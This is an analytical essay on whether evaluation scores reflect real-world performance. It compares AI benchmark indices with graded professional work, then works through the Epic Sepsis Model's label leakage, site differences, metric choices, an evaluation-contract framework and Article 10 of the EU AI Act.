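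The next round gave a different result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the successors of those two. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index, but when Epoch graded their work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2. No model's work on any task met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

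The index is an average, so it can hide differences between models on particular kinds of task. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down an earlier version of the index, in which GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. An employer who needs a lot of programming and no competition math could therefore find a clear difference between two models with almost the same overall score.

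The kind of task matters too. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at work that requires judgement. When given many examples and asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer produced a simple one. Most benchmarks consist of easily graded tasks, which tend to be clearly defined.

Chance may also have contributed. If the November round had 11 tasks, like October's, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the margin of error on the average gap would be about 17 points, and the gap would be only just distinguishable from zero. Epoch is also a single employer with its own standards. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, and ranked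 GPT-6.2 Astra first, although it found the model bad at software engineering.

The comparison is therefore strong evidence that nearly equal index scores do not guarantee work of similar quality, but weak evidence that Claude Fable 5.2 does better work in general. According to Hong and colleagues, the leaders' average score of 65% in October does not mean that they were 65% of the way to automating the job, because they may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or returned the work on every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it. Once Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, Epoch removed that task from the test and partly automated it.

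### Whether a benchmark needs only to predict

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that none of this theory is necessary. An insurer does not need to know why drivers of red cars have more accidents, if they do, and a benchmark that ranks models in order of usefulness is valuable even if nobody can say what it measures. Some evidence supports this reply. Models ranked in nearly the same order on a rebuilt ImageNet test set as on the original. Salaudeen and colleagues also accept that training methods that improve results on several benchmarks tend to help on new tasks.

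If a benchmark is defended on the grounds that its scores predict performance on other tasks, those predictions need to be tested. Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested them for common sense in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They ran 23 open models from six families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on four popular benchmarks, including HellaSwag, and on a revised version of each that filters or rewords the items. They compared the scores with results on eight other tasks that require unstated knowledge, such as tracking a person's false beliefs, recognising sarcasm or judging whether a sequence of physical events is plausible.

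The researchers tested whether the common-sense benchmarks added information beyond model size and scores on three tests of grammar, mathematics and science. They also fitted a prediction formula to five model families and tested it on the sixth. The benchmarks consistently added information about the tasks on false beliefs and physical events, and added some about presupposition, which is what a speaker takes for granted. For three other tasks, the benefit depended on the metric. The benchmarks poorly predicted results on sarcasm and on a task about social and emotional inference. A benchmark about social situations did not reliably predict social tasks better than physical ones, so a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it predicts.

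Benchmarks revised to remove flawed items mostly ranked the models in the same order as the originals and predicted the other tasks no better. The exception was WinoWhat, a reworded version of the pronoun test WinoGrande, which changed the ranking noticeably. A shortcut can therefore inflate every model's score without changing their ranking, so a benchmark may still be useful for comparing models even when it is unclear what their scores mean.

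Noise in the outcomes may explain some of the weak predictions. The task on social and emotional inference had 31 items, so a model's score on it could have a standard error of 9 points. The eight tasks were themselves multiple-choice tests, so the study does not show how well the benchmarks predict a model's performance in actual use.

Two sets of results come closer to real work. Mercor, a company that sells expert-written data for AI, has added private professional tasks to OpenAI's GDPval.

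| Model | Public GDPval | Mercor's version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

The model that came last on the public tasks came first on the new ones, and the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.2. The other four models were within 1.5 points of one another on the public tasks, so their order there means little. Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that private tests are necessary. But the Remote Labor Index provides an independent check on two of the models. Its human judges accepted 8.3% of projects from Opus 4.8 and almost twice as many from Fable 5. Fable 5 also ranked above Opus 4.8 on Mercor's version, but below it on the public tasks.

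A benchmark can predict well across all models and still fail to separate the best ones. Let r be its correlation with real performance across all models, and let u be the spread of scores among the models that a buyer is considering, as a fraction of the spread among all models. If the relation is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, the correlation among the buyer's candidates is

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

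If the correlation across all models is 0.9 (r), and the scores of the models being compared have one fifth of the full group's standard deviation (u = 0.2), the correlation among the compared models is only 0.38. Gevers and Daelemans studied models whose sizes differed by a factor of 72, but most buyers choose among models that are far more alike. A high published correlation therefore gives buyers good reason to dismiss a model that scores 40 points below the others, but little reason to prefer one that scores 2 points above them.

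Predictions can also stop working because people rely on them. If insurers charged more for red cars, careless drivers would buy blue ones. Once developers train models to do well on a particular benchmark, scores can rise without any change in how well the models do the real work that the scores used to predict. Evaluators who defend a benchmark by its predictive value therefore need to repeat the comparison with real work for each new generation of models.

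An accurate ranking also doesn't show how well the models perform. The best of five models may still be too unreliable to use, or may not help the people who use it. In one of the 28 cases in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, nearly 40% of the programs from a coding assistant had security weaknesses, which tests of whether the code runs correctly would not reveal. The paper chose cases that had gone wrong, so they cannot show how often this happens. It proposes measuring usefulness by how much the system changes what a person can do, including later, when they work without it. A model that writes essays for a student could score 100% on essay quality and still leave the student a worse writer.

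## How the three failures combine: a hospital sepsis alarm

The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Its history combines doubtful labels, differences between hospitals and a misleading metric. More than half of US hospitals use software from Epic Systems, which released the model in 2018. Every 15 to 20 minutes, the model uses each patient's records to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100, and it alerts staff if the score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold.

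### Epic's figure and Michigan's

Epic built the first version of the model on data from more than 400,000 patient visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own medical centre and found an AUROC of 0.63.

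| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalisations but missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its accuracy was 80%, while an alarm that never went off would have scored 93%.

Doctors also learned little from the model that they did not already know. Of the 843 septic patients it flagged, 660 received antibiotics promptly. An alert might have helped only the other 183, who made up 7% of all patients with sepsis.

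Michigan's hospital used an alert threshold of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms and more missed cases. It would not have changed the AUROC, which covers every threshold, so the threshold does not explain the gap between Epic's AUROC and Michigan's.

### Labels that depended on doctors

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to Epic's labels. Epic had counted patients as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, although billing practices vary between hospitals. It had also dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised would therefore be labelled "no sepsis".

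The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. An order is a sign that a doctor already suspects an infection, so a model can use it to predict the label and score well without being able to recognise sepsis early. Researchers call this shortcut label leakage.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the timing mattered. They recalculated the results for 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan with three different cut-off times, using each patient's highest risk score before the cut-off.

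| Risk scores counted | AUROC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood of very ill patients, counted as signs of treatment. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The last row tests whether the model warns doctors about sepsis they have not yet suspected, and there it did no better than chance.

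Part of the drop comes from how the researchers summarised each stay. Septic patients stayed for a median of 268 hours and other patients for 86, so septic patients had more chances of a high score when all scores counted. They met the criteria for sepsis after a median of 5 hours, so they had far fewer chances at the second cut-off. With stays of these lengths, a program that issued an independent random number every 20 minutes would have an AUROC of about 0.76 at the first cut-off and 0.05 at the second. Real risk scores change slowly, so the effect on the model must be much smaller, but 0.87 is probably too high and 0.62 too low.

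A study at another hospital also suggests that the labels mattered. It used diagnosis codes to identify sepsis and found an AUROC of 0.83, close to Epic's own figure. The age of the data may have contributed too. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) cites an analysis by the news site STAT that found the model's performance had dropped significantly over time.

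### The updated model at four health systems

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus. Hospitals can now tune the model on their own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version at four health systems. The study was prospective, meaning it used the risk scores that the model produced in daily use after each health system had tuned and installed it. It covered 227,091 visits between 2023 and 2025, including emergency department visits, and 7,401 patients developed sepsis. To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold that caught 60% of septic patients at each one.

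| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic patients left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests of the new version. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same four sites, and the new one scored higher at each one. When the researchers counted only risk scores from before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site.

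The differences between sites matter to any hospital relying on another hospital's figures. A threshold of 37 caught 60% of septic patients at Emory, but at Michigan it had to be 14 to catch as many. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large referral centres, whose patients have more complicated illnesses and often develop sepsis later in their stay. The researchers think such cases are harder to predict.

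The excluded patients affect the claim too. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored risk scores from the first hour if a blood count was not yet available, and they left out patients who became septic in that hour. This exclusion removed 30% of the septic patients at Michigan. If those patients count as missed, the alarm caught about 42% of septic patients there instead of 60%.

The labels still depend partly on what doctors do. Under the definition in this study, a patient has sepsis only if someone orders a culture and gives antibiotics, so the labels miss untreated cases. An alert may also prompt a doctor to do both, and a false alarm would then be recorded as correct. Wong and colleagues think this is unlikely to have had much effect, because the sepsis rate did not change when the new model was introduced. But all four systems had used the old model's alerts before then, so the earlier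 rate may already have included cases mislabelled in this way.

### Which sepsis, and which patients

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the updated model at nine hospitals in and around Boston without showing clinicians the risk scores, so the alarm could not influence the labels. They then applied three established definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 visits.

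| Definition and its usual purpose | Patients with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1, for reporting hospital quality | 2,366 | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3, for research | 5,832 | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, for public health statistics | 3,881 | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |

The model was trained on Sepsis-3 labels but scored higher on SEP-1. Timing may explain this, since the AUROC is highest for the definition that dates onset latest, which allows the most time for data to accumulate.

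The choice of patients mattered even more than the definition. About two thirds of the visits were to emergency departments and ended without admission, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. Much of the overall score reflects the fairly easy task of telling septic patients from people who were well enough to go home. A doctor on a ward needs the model to identify sepsis among patients who are all ill enough to be admitted.

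Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model performed about as well before doctors recognised sepsis as it did overall. This is true of risk scores from before the first order for antibiotics or a blood culture. But when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, the Sepsis-3 AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, which is harder to reconcile with their conclusion.

### One model, 0.86 and 0.62

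In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on the same patients and labels, and changed only whether they scored it per patient or per prediction. They used 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston, where the updated model also ran silently.

The researchers first gave each hospitalisation a single score. For patients who developed sepsis, they used the highest risk score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, and a threshold of 25 produced about six false alerts for each true one.

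They then scored the predictions as a doctor would see them. At every hour from the second onwards, they took the highest recent risk score and checked whether the patient developed sepsis in the next eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one.

The first method makes the alarm look better for two reasons. It doesn't count a false alert on Monday for a patient who develops sepsis on Thursday. Patients without sepsis also tended to go home within hours, which left little time for a false alert. Tuttle and colleagues point out that nobody can choose the right eight hours in advance, because they depend on when sepsis begins.

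Many hospitals silence further alerts for a while after the first one. When the researchers simulated eight hours of silence, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later ones closer to the onset of sepsis.

Other hospitals had better results for individual predictions. Wong and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 over the next 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 over the next eight. Both studies used versions tuned to local patients. Tuttle and colleagues used the general version and calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission, so the fact that sepsis is most common soon after arrival could not raise the model's score.

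| Claim | Figure that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Patients who develop sepsis have higher peak risk scores than others | 0.86 per hospitalisation |
| The current risk score shows who will develop sepsis in the next eight hours | 0.62 per prediction |
| Staff can treat each alert as a probable case | 24 false alerts for each true one |
| The alarm recognises sepsis before doctors suspect it | 0.47 for the old version at Michigan, 0.80 to 0.90 for the new one at four systems |
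| The alarm will work at a particular hospital | That hospital's own results |
| Patients do better because of the alerts | None of these, because it takes a comparison of patients with and without alerts |

### Errors that add up or cancel

Each kind of failure usually pushes a score in one direction, though most have exceptions.

| Failure | Usual effect on the score | Exception |
|---|---|---|
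| Wrong labels, unrelated to the system's mistakes | Too low | Too high if the system is right less than half the time on a two-way choice |
| Wrong labels that match the system's mistakes | Too high | |
| Labels that depend on the system's inputs | Too high | |
| Test cases easier than those in use | Too high | Too low if the makers chose hard cases |
| Test cases that the system saw in training | Too high | |
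| Changes in the world since the test | Too high | Too low if cases have become easier |
| A metric that is easier to satisfy than the claim | Too high | Too low if the metric rejects good work |

Most of these errors make a system look better than it is. For the first version of the sepsis model, leaky labels and old data probably both did so. But failures can also cancel. Suppose a hospital wants an alarm for its wards, where it would classify 80% of patients correctly. The hospital tests it on emergency patients, who are easier, and it classifies 90% of them correctly. If 12.5% of the test labels are wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the alarm's mistakes, the reported accuracy is

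0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 80%.

The reported score of 80% is correct for the wards, but only because the errors from the wrong labels and the unrepresentative patients cancel out. If the hospital corrects the labels but keeps the same patients, the score rises to 90%, which is 10 points too high.

### Finding the assumption that failed

A single accuracy figure cannot show which assumption failed. Suppose a developer reports 90% accuracy for a sepsis alarm, but a hospital measures 80% on its own patients. The hospital's labels may be inaccurate, its patients may be harder to classify, or errors in the developer's labels may have inflated the original figure.

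Experts can tell these explanations apart by relabelling a random sample of cases from each side, without seeing the recorded labels or the alarm's output.

| Explanation | Developer's cases, expert labels | Hospital's cases, expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's labels are wrong | 90% | 90% |
| The hospital's patients are harder | 90% | 80% |
| The developer's labels flattered the alarm | 80% | 80% |

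About 200 cases each from the hospital and the developer would be enough to detect differences of this size. If the hospital's cases are harder, a sample of the developer's recent cases would show whether the difference is due to location or changes over time.

To check the metric, evaluators can use the same expert-labelled cases to measure the claimed capability directly, for example as the share of septic patients the alarm flags before a doctor acts. A sample of 200 ordinary patients would contain only about six with sepsis, so evaluators would have to select extra septic patients and reweight the results. Kamran and colleagues' cut-off at the first sign of treatment takes less work to apply and checks the same claim using times already in the records, but it would not detect sepsis that everybody missed.

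### Misplaced trust and needless distrust

Jacovi and colleagues propose a test for whether trust is warranted. Researchers measure how much people trust a system, change the system's ability, for instance by handicapping it, and measure people's trust again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

The same manipulation can test an evaluation. Researchers could swap vital signs and laboratory results between patients in stored records, while leaving each patient's treatment orders unchanged. The model could then no longer recognise sepsis from the patient's condition. If its AUROC hardly fell, the evaluation would mostly be measuring what doctors had already decided.

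Measuring the staff's trust is harder. Nobody could responsibly weaken an alarm on a real ward. In a simulation the staff risk nothing, so by Jacovi and colleagues' definition there is no trust to measure. Improving the alarm on a real ward is a safer test. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study replaced the old model with a better one and changed nothing else about how staff handled alerts. If the staff's trust depended on the alarm's ability, they should have acted on a larger share of alerts after the switch. That share would also rise somewhat because more of the flagged patients were visibly ill.

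Staff learn slowly from experience alone. If the share of correct alerts falls from 4% to 2%, a nurse would need to follow up about 480 alerts to have an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false conclusion. Trust can also be affected by other things, such as a tool's interface. Jacovi and colleagues cite a case in which the interface made doctors more confident in the tool without making them significantly more accurate.

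Hospitals misplaced their trust when they installed the first version to find sepsis their doctors had missed. Epic's figure of 0.76 to 0.83 was no good reason to expect early warnings, because it could have been just as high if the model had only learned to recognise doctors' suspicions. According to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 organisations were still using that version in August 2025.

However, a hospital that dismissed the same model outright because of the 0.63 might have distrusted it needlessly. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, ran a randomised study of the alerts in its emergency department in 2019. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that staff saw the alerts for 285 patients, while the system silenced them for another 313. Patients in the first group received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive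 and out of hospital.

These results are compatible with Michigan's. An alert can help by making a busy team act sooner, even when they already suspect sepsis. The trial is evidence that alerts improved care in one emergency department, although Michigan's figures show that the model does not reliably find sepsis that clinicians have missed. Other emergency departments cannot assume the same benefit. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the first version caught only 14.7% of cases at two county hospitals, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

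### An evaluation contract

Evaluators can make failures like these easier to find by writing down their assumptions before they interpret the data. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "evaluation contract" for data from systems already in use. It lists what must hold for the data to support a comparison between systems. Jacovi and colleagues use "contract" differently, to mean the behaviour a user relies on.

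Their example is California's requirement that companies testing self-driving cars report their mileage and every disengagement, when a car leaves self-driving mode. The reports describe each company's testing and were never meant to rank them. Suppose company A drives 90,000 miles on quiet roads and 10,000 on busy ones, with 1 disengagement per 1,000 quiet miles and 10 per 1,000 busy miles. It reports 190 disengagements. Company B has half A's rate on each kind of road, but it drives 10,000 quiet miles and 90,000 busy ones, so it reports 455. B looks more than twice as bad over the same total distance, although its cars do better on both kinds of road.

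US crash reports have a different weakness, which is that they omit mileage. A study by the company Waymo, covering 7.14 million miles, compared crashes per mile with those of human drivers. But outsiders lack Waymo's detailed records, so the company is best able to make the comparison but also has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues recommend openness about methods and independent replication, and do not think evaluators should exclude such companies.

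The contract has five parts, which also fit the sepsis alarm.

| What evaluators state | Self-driving cars | Sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The capability | Driving safely | Recognising sepsis before doctors do |
| The exposure | Miles driven | Hours of monitoring, or number of predictions |
| The conditions | Roads, weather and traffic | Hospitals, wards and kinds of patient |
| How events enter the data | Which incidents companies must report | Which orders make a case count as sepsis |
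| Access and independence | Companies hold the driving records | Epic ran the first validation itself |

Anyone who had filled in the last column before 2018 would have found the main objections to Epic's original figure. The contract does not set a standard for how well each condition must hold. Lin and colleagues present it as a concept that others still need to turn into procedures.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

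The EU AI Act makes some of this a legal duty. Article 10 requires representative test data with few errors, and a less familiar part, Article 10(2)(d), covers assumptions about what the data measure and represent. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) draws attention to that part.

Data can be free of errors and still record the wrong thing. A billing record may correctly show that a hospital charged for sepsis but not when the patient became septic. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that US health systems used to decide who needed extra care. It predicted future costs as a stand-in for future needs. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, largely because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs.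 Correcting mistakes in the cost records would not have fixed this.

Article 10 concerns data, so it covers the labels and the choice of cases but not the metric. A developer could meet it with well-labelled data from representative patients and still report a score of 0.86 per hospitalisation to a hospital that needs to know how many alerts will be false. Other articles of the Act cover accuracy and the information that developers must give to users.

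Mukundan and colleagues would add a "Validity Case" for each consequential claim. An institution would state the claim, its evidence, and what happens if the evidence fails, such as a narrower permitted use or a review of past decisions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose a stricter rule for tests of dangerous abilities in advanced AI. Developers would publish their assumptions for outside experts to review, and would have to stop development if they could not justify them. For a sepsis alarm, narrowing its use often makes more sense than stopping altogether. A hospital whose alarm works in the emergency department but not in intensive care can switch it off only in intensive care.
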